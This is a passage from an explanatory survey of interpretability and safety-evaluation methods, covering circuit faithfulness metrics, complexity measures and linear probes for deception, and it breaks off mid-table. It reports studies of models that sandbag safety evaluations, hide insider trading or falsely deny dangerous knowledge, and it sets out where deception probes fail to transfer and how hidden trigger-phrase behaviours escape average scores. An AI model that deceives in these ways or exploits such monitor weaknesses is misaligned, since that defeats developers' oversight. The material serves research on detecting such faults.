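Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests what each part computes. Suppose a model classifies the sum of two numbers as odd or even, and the hypothesis is that part A computes whether the first number is even, part B does the same for the second, and nothing else matters.

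1. Choose an input, such as 4 + 7.
2. Choose another input at random whose first number is also even, such as 12 + 3, and take A's activation from it.
3. Choose another whose second number is also odd, such as 6 + 9, and take B's activation from it.
4. Pass these two activations to the part that combines them, and fill in every other part from random inputs.
5. Check whether the answer is still "odd", and repeat for many inputs.

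If A also carries the size of the first number and the output depends on it, the swaps will change some answers and lower the score. In a deeper model, the tester repeats the substitution at every earlier step, so each path from input to output gets its own input. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) notes that this often makes the method impractical.

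### Completeness and minimality

A faithful circuit can leave out parts that the model uses. Suppose either of two parts, A or B, is enough to produce a behaviour. A circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, but a developer who disables A will find that B still produces the behaviour. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who described the IOI circuit, test for this by removing the same set of parts K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and comparing their performance F:

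incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

If K contains only A, the circuit fails but the model still succeeds, so the difference is large. In a complete circuit, the difference is small for every K, but a circuit with n parts has 2ⁿ possible choices of K, too many to check when n is large. Complement accuracy takes less computation. It is the model's accuracy with the whole circuit removed, and it should be near chance.

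A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary edges. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, measure the effect of removing an edge e as

δ(e) = average over inputs x of |s(C, x) − s(C without e, x)|,

where s is the score on the task. The two goals can conflict. In a circuit with both A and B, removing B changes nothing, so a search for the smallest circuit would discard the backup that completeness requires.

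### How the ablation changes the score

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. They then retested the IOI circuit, for which Kevin Wang and colleagues had reported a score of 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the score. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with resampled values instead of averages. Scores were also lower when they ablated at every word position instead of only those outside the circuit's specified positions. Depending on the combination of methods, scores ranged from below zero to above 100%. The version closest to the original hypothesis, with edges at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%.

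The score also depends on whether the leads are averaged before dividing or the percentages are averaged afterward. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1.5. Dividing the average leads gives 100%, although the circuit's lead differs from the model's on both prompts. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 300%, gives 187.5%. Scores for single IOI prompts had an interquartile range of up to 50% and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent.

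Even when people design a model's algorithm by hand, which edges belong in the correct circuit depends on the type of ablation. One tiny transformer, compiled from a program instead of trained, computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing the edge's values with zeros destroys this information, so the edge belongs in the circuit under that ablation, but resampling the values from another input changes nothing, which makes the edge unnecessary. Three automatic search methods had seemed to miss part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same type of ablation as the searches, all three methods found it exactly.

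The problem also appears in newer models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their values hardly varied between questions, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model needs, and the tests gave no evidence that they held information about any particular capital.

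### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A score needs a standard of comparison. Shi and colleagues turned the ideal properties of a circuit into three statistical tests.

- Equivalence asks whether the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to do better on a random example. The circuit's share of wins must be within ten percentage points of half.
- Independence removes the circuit and asks whether the remaining model's scores are still statistically related to the full model's.
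- Minimality compares each edge's δ(e) with the effect of removing an edge from a randomly added path, which is presumably unnecessary.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | fail | pass | pass |
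| Docstring (naming the next variable in code documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

Removing about half the edges from the greater-than circuit and 20% from the IOI circuit had little effect on their faithfulness. Still, both circuits matched the model better than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model, so the original researchers had found real structure in it.

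A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no problem. With too few examples, a flawed circuit would also pass, just as an unsafe model can pass a short safety test. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often flawed circuits would pass in this way.

Comparing a circuit with random parts also doesn't show that it is specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models and measured

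necessity = (accuracy without random parts − accuracy without the circuit) / original accuracy.

For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random parts. But removing another task's circuit did almost as much damage. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with one search method and 5.4 with another. Circuits made of single neurons were much more specific to their tasks, but they varied from one example to the next. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example were selected for at least half of all examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends testing for specificity, along with necessity, sufficiency and the effect of swapping activations between inputs.

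### Different explanations with the same score

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a perfect score identifies a single explanation. They trained an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its behaviour perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 possible ways to assign logic gates to the neurons, or about 45,500 in total.

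They also did the reverse, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change to the network's activations, and checked whether the algorithm and the network gave the same output. They tried only two algorithms, and both matched perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements.

The ambiguity grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. A large language model is bigger than these networks and performs more tasks, so it is hard to predict from these results how ambiguous its explanations will be.

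Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found similar ambiguity in GPT-2. They searched for circuits that perform indirect object identification (IOI) when all edges outside the circuit are set to zero, and added a penalty for reusing edges from earlier circuits. Two of the circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, were both 100% accurate but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the pair. Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

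These results also show that low complement accuracy, normally a sign that a circuit contains everything needed for the task, can be misleading. With the first circuit removed, the model was right 46% of the time, close to chance for a choice between two names. Yet the second circuit, which has over 90% of its edges outside the first, performs the task perfectly. The search had also explicitly optimised for completeness, so a good result on that measure is less surprising.

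Circuits that look different may still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in the text. They used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and varied how common the tokens were. The circuits differed, but edges found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. A core shared by most groups kept at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a positive control, they trained small transformers to use two different rules, and the same analysis detected the difference.

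Their comparison also depended on the scoring method. A common method keeps every outgoing edge of each source node in the circuit, instead of only the edges the circuit selects. This raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

Noise in the search can therefore explain some of the variety that Chen and colleagues found, but not the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues checked every circuit and still found different logic gates that fit the same neurons. According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), claims in this research often go beyond the evidence, for example when researchers conclude from a low loss that they have found "the circuit".

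### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss one reply, which is that an explanation only has to predict what a model will do and help people control it. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an explanation faithful relative to a stated family of interventions if it predicts their effects within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered the altered states they create. Most models never train with whole layers set to zero, so zero ablation would usually fail the second condition.

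A second experiment by Yavuz supports the reply. Three models answered two-step questions. In one, the intermediate step is Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, and the answer is Scar, the villain. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying the activations of 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 was enough on its own, so neither subset was the only possible cause.

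The neurons' combined effects were still predictable. The sum of their individual effects, with one scaling factor, accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation in the effects of all 4,096 subsets. The full group's effects carried over to rewordings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions.

Two explanations can make the same predictions for every tested intervention but different predictions for untested ones. Suppose a model refuses requests about nerve agents, either because it detects dangerous chemistry or because it detects the agents' names. If every test prompt contains a name, both explanations predict the results perfectly. A developer needs to know which is right because they predict different responses to a request that describes the molecule without naming it. A score on the original prompts can't measure what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness, an explanation's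 success on observations that were unavailable when someone devised it.

### Benchmarks and practical tasks

Several benchmarks now compare interpretability methods under fixed rules. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models. One track scores methods for finding circuits. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and takes the area under the curve, so the score doesn't depend on a single size. The other track tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable. Distributed alignment search, which learns from examples labelled with the variable, did best on this track. SAE features did no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

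*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark. Entrants improved circuit-finding by combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable effects. Methods that used non-linear functions made substantial gains on the second track.

These scores still measure agreement with a model on a controlled task. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) also tested SAEs on practical uses, such as removing knowledge from a model, and found that better scores on the usual proxy measures did not reliably lead to better results. In *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark for steering models towards a concept, prompting the model worked better than changing its activations with SAE features. A high loss-recovered score therefore gives a developer little reason to expect that an SAE will help with a safety task.

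*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) proposes a competition on advanced reasoning models because the highly controlled settings of existing benchmarks limit what they reveal about frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute says in its *Interpretability* research agenda that nobody has yet shown any method of intervening on a model's internal representations to be a reliable, central technique. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods, including SAEs, on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three standards, though these ratings are the paper's judgements, not measurements.

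### Why an average score can miss a rare mechanism

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever a prompt contains a certain code phrase, which happens once in a million prompts, and otherwise answers normally. An explanation omits this mechanism but reproduces the model perfectly on every other prompt. If the explanation's loss on the affected prompts is 20 higher than the model's, its average loss is higher by 20 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.00002. With the same normal and ablated losses as in the SAE example, the explanation would recover 99.9998% of the loss. The SAE in that example left 0.5 unexplained, 25,000 times as much, so it could be missing many such mechanisms.

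In the running case, the omitted mechanism would produce about 1,000 harmful answers in a billion requests. The omission probably wouldn't affect the score, because a random sample of 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of containing the code phrase. Using KL divergence instead of loss doesn't help, since it is also an average over the sampled prompts.

AISI notes that training an SAE to keep few features active can also produce features with "holes", which fail to respond to some examples of the concept they seem to capture. A feature for dangerous chemistry could respond to nearly every relevant prompt and still miss the ones an attacker uses.

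Publishing the worst scores alongside the average would help only if the test set includes the rare prompts where the explanation fails. A developer can instead use a positive control. The developer trains a copy of the model to misbehave on a secret phrase, then asks researchers who don't know the phrase to explain the copy. If their explanation scores 99% but omits the fault, a score of 99% on the real model is no evidence that the real model lacks a similar fault.

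## Measures of a network's complexity

Explaining a model takes a lot of work and can still miss a rare mechanism. A complexity measure instead gives one number for the whole network, which researchers hope will indicate how the network behaves on new inputs. Suppose two networks both answer 1,000 training sums correctly, but one has memorised the answers and the other has learned to add. Their training losses are equal, yet only the second will get new sums right. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) reason in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that memorising takes up more of the weights than a general rule does, so a measure of the information in the weights could distinguish the two networks.

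A model may have learned to refuse dangerous requests in general, or it may have learned to refuse only the kinds that appeared in training, which can be a safety failure. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* notes that infinitely many functions fit the training data but differ elsewhere, so the training loss can't show which of them a model has learned.

### Norms and sharpness

Two older measures, the norm and sharpness, are simple to compute. The norm is the overall size of the weights, for example the sum of their squares. Sharpness is how much the loss rises when the weights shift slightly, in random directions or in the direction that raises it most. A network with low sharpness doesn't need precise weights, so it takes less information to describe. Researchers therefore expected such networks to do well on new data.

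In 2019, Jiang and colleagues tested this idea by evaluating more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained models, according to *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026). For each training setting, such as the learning rate, they compared models that differed only in that setting. They then computed Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that the measure ranked correctly minus the share it ranked wrongly, and averaged it over the settings. Sharpness measures were the most promising family, according to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022). But two measures that combined sharpness with norms scored only 0.360 and 0.398. If there are no ties, a score of 0.4 means ranking 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

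A measure that scores 0.9 when the learning rate changes and −0.1 when the batch size changes would also average 0.4. Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that averages can hide such failures, and that measures should be judged by how consistently they perform across training conditions.

Later results give little reason for more confidence. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that sharpness correlated strongly with test error within subgroups of similar image models, but the correlations across subgroups were only 0.30 and −0.36. Sharpness mostly reflected the learning rate, even where the learning rate did not help predict test error. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that a new version of the measure correlates strongly with the gap between training and test loss. However, this version has an adjustable constant, and the reported figures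 use whichever value gave the highest correlation, so they overstate how well the measure would predict the gap if the constant were chosen in advance.

Both measures can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. For example, a network with two weights computes y = abx and should output x, so its loss is (ab − 1)². The weights a = 1, b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 compute the same function, but the sum of squares is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Raising b by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to the loss for the first pair and 0.01 for the second, so the second looks 100 times sharper in that direction.

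### The local learning coefficient

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a measure that avoids this problem. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained weights w* whose loss is at most ε above the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero,

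V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is usually a minor correction. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

With one weight and a loss of w², the excess loss is at most ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Lowering ε from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁸ shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by only a factor of 10. An unused weight adds nothing to λ. If the data fix each of d weights separately, as w² does, λ is d/2, its highest possible value.

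In the abx example, λ is 1/2 at both settings because the data determine only the product ab. So λ behaves like a count of the constraints on the weights and ignores how steeply the loss rises along each one.

The theory connects this count to description length. Urdshals and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a code that first describes a model and then uses it to encode n data points needs about λ ln n more nats (about 1.44 bits each) than a code based on the true distribution. In Bayesian learning, where each setting of the weights gets a probability based on its fit to the data, a region around a solution with loss L has a total probability roughly proportional to n^(−λ) × e^(−nL). With a million data points and equal losses, a solution with λ = 10 is about 10¹² times as probable as one with λ = 12. The λ = 12 solution would make up this difference if its loss were just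 0.00003 lower per data point.

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss downhill, rather than by Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls it a central open question whether the theory also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights. The standard estimator uses the average loss of nearby weight settings:

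λ̂ = nβ × (E[Lₙ(w)] − Lₙ(w*)), with β = 1/ln n.

Here Lₙ is the average loss on n data points. The expectation is over weight settings drawn with probability proportional to exp(−nβLₙ(w)) times a factor that penalizes distance from w*. For n = 1,000,000, nβ is about 72,400. If the loss is w² and the penalty is negligible, the average excess loss is 1/(2nβ), or about 0.0000069, and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ), and the result is 1/4.

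The draws usually come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data and adds random noise. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) explain in *From Global to Local* that existing proofs of SGLD's correctness rest on assumptions that fail for some networks with many equivalent solutions. They tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together and have known values of λ. On networks with up to about 100 million weights, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. But many SGLD runs diverged at the step sizes where SGLD was accurate. A version that adapts the step to each weight was accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

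A developer can't tune the step size this way on a language model, because nobody knows its true λ. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact algorithm, but only for models with two parameters. When Hitchcock and Hoogland sampled attention heads in a small transformer, the adaptive version failed visibly if the steps were too large, while SGLD could return a plausible but inaccurate number with no warning.

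The problem is worse in a larger model. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, ran SGLD with standard settings on Pythia-1B, an open language model. In 160 steps, a typical run moved the weights by about three times their usual size, and none of the 48 runs ended at weights that kept the model's predictions intact. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, though the true λ cannot be, because the runs had drifted to weights that fit the test data better than the trained ones did. A penalty strong enough to keep the weights nearby outweighed the loss so heavily that the samples reflected only the penalty.

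Ji and colleagues also calculated the part of the estimate that comes from the curvature of the loss, without sampling the network's weights. This part kept growing as they made the measurement more sensitive to small curvatures. The last hundredfold increase in sensitivity they tested raised it about 16-fold. A published λ̂ for a language model therefore means little without the settings that produced it.

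### Tracking the coefficient through training

A biased estimate could still be useful if it rises and falls with the true value. Urdshals and colleagues compared λ̂ with compressibility across training checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They measured how far they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with a higher λ̂ were generally harder to compress. When they compressed the models by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. This is good evidence that λ̂ reflects the information in the weights, but they did not use λ̂ to predict any behaviour.

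Ji and colleagues looked for a connection between loss geometry and particular mechanisms. They used ablations to find 26 parts of Pythia-1B that help it close nested brackets, then measured the loss geometry (λ̂) of all 144 attention heads and MLPs at 154 checkpoints. This time they kept the altered weights close enough to the originals to preserve the model's predictions. In the final model, the ranking of parts by λ̂ correlated at 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of removing them. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16.

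During training, changes in a part's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in the effect of removing that part. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, since replacing each part's own effects with the median effects of all parts only lowered it to 0.50. A simpler measure is how sharply the predictions respond when a part's output is scaled slightly up or down. It had a correlation of 0.97 and was specific to each part, so it worked much better than total curvature for finding out which part is changing.

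### Susceptibilities

The same samples of nearby weights can show how a model would respond to different training data. A susceptibility measures how the average of some quantity φ, such as the loss on a benchmark, would change if one training example counted slightly more:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where ℓ is the loss on that example, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is over the sampled weights. Suppose there are two equally likely samples. In one, ℓ − L is 0.1 above its average and the benchmark loss is 0.2 above its average; in the other, both are below by the same amounts. The covariance is 0.02 and χ is −0.02, so giving the example more weight should lower the benchmark loss.

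*Structural Inference* (2025) used susceptibilities to separate groups of attention heads whose functions were already known in a transformer with three million parameters. It names sampling quality as its main limitation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) found 510 interpretable clusters of responses in Pythia-14M, of which 50.8% matched features from sparse autoencoders. *Patterning* (2026) ran the calculation in reverse, reweighting the training data to speed up or delay the formation of a circuit that continues repeated patterns.

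In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied this to a nine-billion-parameter reward model. Reward models score answers during a chatbot's training, and many favour long or heavily formatted ones. Wang and colleagues calculated which training pairs to emphasise so that the model would do better when the worse answer had the more elaborate style, accepting some loss of accuracy when the better answer did. After retraining, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the first kind of comparison and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the second. Overall accuracy barely changed.

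Retraining confirmed that the method had correctly predicted the direction of both changes. The retrained model also did much worse on safety prompts that it should have answered. Wang and colleagues traced most of this decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by ablation. They noticed the fault because a benchmark covered it. Susceptibilities can help a developer find the cause of a known fault, but the developer has to choose φ first.

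### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds turn complexity into a guarantee about new data. Before seeing the data, someone chooses a probability distribution over models, the prior P. Training produces another distribution, Q, which may be concentrated around the trained weights. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n independent examples, a common form of the bound states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

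average loss on new data ≤ average loss on the examples + √{[D(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n)}.

The complexity measure here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P), which is small if training produces a distribution Q close to the prior P. Suppose n is 1,000,000, δ is 0.05, the training error is 2% and the divergence is 10,000 nats. The square-root term is then 0.071, so the error on new data is at most 9.1%. If the divergence were two million nats, the bound would exceed 100%. Researchers call such a bound vacuous because it rules out no possible error rate.

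Language models have so many weights that the bound is often vacuous, and one remedy is to compress the model. If the prior gives every file of a certain length the same probability, the divergence is the compressed model's length in bits times ln 2. A model with a billion weights stored at two bits each has a divergence of about 1.4 billion nats, and would need about 69 billion independent examples to bring the square root down to 0.1. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces progress from a three-layer network for handwritten digits in 2017 to Llama 2 in 2024. It notes that the Llama 2 bound applies to versions compressed to two bits per weight and may not hold for the original model.

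Another remedy is to bound the error from a smaller choice, as *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) does for a prompt chosen for a fixed model. Choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, with all tokens equally likely under the prior, gives a divergence of 216 nats. With 1,000 examples, the bound is then 33 percentage points above the measured error. If the prior gave each chosen token a probability of 1/20, the bound would be 18 points above it. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) makes the general point that strong guarantees need priors that already favour good predictors.

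Newer work covers other parts of a developer's pipeline. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) concerns training on tasks with checkable answers. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses a tighter form of the inequality to bound the error of models that grade other models' answers. Such a bound could help with release decisions, since a grading model's mistakes directly affect the measured harm rate.

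An ordinary test usually gives a better bound on the harm rate p than PAC-Bayes does. To bound p at one in a million, the test needs about three million trials on fresh prompts with no failures. A tighter PAC-Bayes bound for the case of zero observed failures would need about 10 billion examples if the divergence were 10,000 nats. PAC-Bayes needs more data because it reuses the training data, which a developer who can collect fresh prompts doesn't need to do. Both bounds need a linking assumption before they apply to deployment.

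### From complexity to harm

Sharpness, norms and PAC-Bayes bounds concern average performance, so they can miss rare faults, as explanation scores can. The local learning coefficient has a different weakness, which is that it counts constraints but ignores the size of their effects. In Ji and colleagues' one-weight example, the loss is ½s²(w − 1)². The coefficient is 1/2 for every s above zero, but changing the weight from 1 to zero raises the loss by s²/2, which can be very small or very large.

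A less complex model isn't always safer, either. A model that answers every request may well be simpler than one that has learned which to refuse.

To use a value of λ̂ as evidence, a developer would need its likelihood ratio. No established result provides one for λ̂ or any other complexity measure, or maps a value to a rate of harmful behaviour. AISI lists it as an open problem whether local learning coefficients, measured during training, can predict sudden changes in a model's capabilities or honesty. If they can, a developer could use jumps in λ̂ to choose which checkpoints to test more thoroughly. The developer could check this with positive controls, by training models that become dishonest at a known point and measuring whether λ̂ changes there, and how often it changes just as much in models that stay honest.

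## Scores from detectors that read internal activations

Complexity measures describe a whole network, but a developer may want to know whether the model is misbehaving in a single answer. A probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, scores each answer for a property such as deception. Developers can use probes during testing to find faults that aren't visible in an answer's text, or after release to monitor live traffic. The model computes the activations anyway, so running a probe adds very little computation.

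### How a linear probe produces a score

A linear probe takes the activations h that the model produces at one layer for one token, and computes

s = w · h + b,

where w contains one weight for each activation and b is a constant. With w = (2, −1), b = −1 and h = (1.5, 0.5), for example, s is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5. Logistic regression converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is 82% here. To train the probe, a researcher collects activations from examples with known labels, such as 1 for deceptive and 0 for honest, and adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible.

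An answer has many tokens, so the researcher also needs a rule for combining their scores. Averaging is the simplest, but it can hide a short harmful passage in a long text. If ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1, the average is −0.94. Taking the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives 5, but longer harmless texts are then more likely to score highly by chance.

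The researcher then picks a cut-off, and every case that scores above it raises an alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering the cut-off never lowers either rate.

Papers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which covers all cut-offs at once. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful cases score 3 and 5, and three harmless ones score 1, 2 and 4. The harmful case scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means harmful cases tend to score lower than harmless ones.

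### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose one case in 100,000 is harmful and a detector finds 95% of harmful cases. A million cases include ten harmful ones, and the detector finds 9.5 of them on average. Its false alarms are the cases it flags among the other 999,990.

| False-positive rate | True alarms per million cases | False alarms per million cases | Share of alarms that are true |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
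| 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |

In the running case of a billion requests, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about ten million false alarms. The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. It is 95 in the first row and 9,500 in the last. Even at 9,500, most alarms are false, because the prior odds are about one to 100,000.

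False alarms can badly distort an estimate of the harm rate, as a judge model's errors can. In the first row, a developer could correct for them by subtracting the expected false-positive rate of 1% from the share of cases that raise an alarm, then dividing by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. But if the false-positive rate were actually 1.01%, the estimated harm rate would be about 12 times too high.

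### Why equal AUROCs can mislead

Two hypothetical detectors, A and B, both have an AUROC of 0.95. Detector A gives 90% of harmful cases a higher score than any harmless case, and scores the other 10% like harmless ones. Detector B gives 90% of harmless cases a lower score than any harmful case, and scores the other 10% like harmful ones.

If ten cases in a million are harmful, A can find nine of them with almost no false alarms, while B produces about 90,000 false alarms to find the same number. If the developer can tolerate only 100 false alarms, A still finds 90% of the harmful cases, while B finds 0.1%. B is better only for someone who wants to miss almost no harmful cases, because finding 99% of them requires a false-positive rate of 9.9% with B and 90% with A.

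*AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects false statements, measured on a benchmark of deception by models that use tools. The probe detected 56.8% of deceptive runs when the cut-off gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it gave them on 1%. The false-alarm rate for whole runs may be higher, since each contains several turns. If one alarm is enough to flag a run and turns are independent, a run of 20 harmless turns has an 18% chance of being flagged at the 1% cut-off. The probe also read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed text that Gemini had written, so it could not have read Gemini's own intentions.

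### The 2025 deception probes

In their 2025 paper *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested whether a probe trained on simple statements could detect more elaborate deception by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the training examples come in pairs. Both examples in a pair have the model give the same factual statement as its answer, but one instructs it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. Since the answers are identical, the probe has to learn how the instruction changed the activations. Natarajan and colleagues also leave out the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the finished statement is true.

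Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on a model that hides insider trading from its manager and on one that deliberately does badly in safety evaluations (sandbagging). AUROCs were above 0.96, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites a figure of 0.999. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compared types of probe and found that logistic regression was best at separating deceptive answers from text unrelated to deception.

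*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports a successful reproduction that set the cut-off using 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers. With 1,000 harmless examples, a cut-off that flags 1% of them depends on the ten highest scores. A sample of that size is far too small to confirm a false-alarm rate of at most 0.01%, which at 95% confidence would take about 30,000 harmless examples without an alarm.

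### New domains and larger models

Natarajan and colleagues applied the same recipe to Gemma 2 9B and ten sets of test answers, and the average AUROC was 0.689. The score was 0.984 on a game in which the model has to convince someone of a falsehood, but 0.518 on sandbagging. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, it was 0.374, worse than guessing. Probes trained and tested on different parts of the same set scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations held enough information to separate the answers, though such a probe may rely on quirks of its own dataset.

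In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found even worse transfer in Mistral Small 24B. Across four kinds of lie and two layers, a logistic probe averaged an AUROC of 0.47. When the model falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous, the AUROC was about 0.14, and the probe detected at most 1% of the lies at its standard cut-off. In a convincing game like the one above, it detected at least 91%. Reversing the score would help with the denials but ruin the results on the game. A probe trained on the same kind of lie it was tested on, using activations from a follow-up question, averaged an AUROC of 0.93.

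Kumar tested four sizes of Gemma 3, from one to 27 billion parameters. On ordinary text, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.998 at every size. When the models answered in another style, such as a pirate's or a sarcastic speaker's, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the four-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the largest. After Kumar added four styles to the training data, the probe for the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.983 on four other styles.

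In the second experiment on the largest model, the extra training styles raised the probe's score on the four unseen styles by only 0.062. That experiment also used a different layer, and a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 there. Most of the apparent recovery therefore has another cause, probably the change of layer, although Kumar concludes that the fragility comes from narrow training data.

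### Production traffic

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyber attacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other traffic, including prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The table compares three probes with a language model that reads and judges each prompt.

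| Detector | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed multi-turn attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
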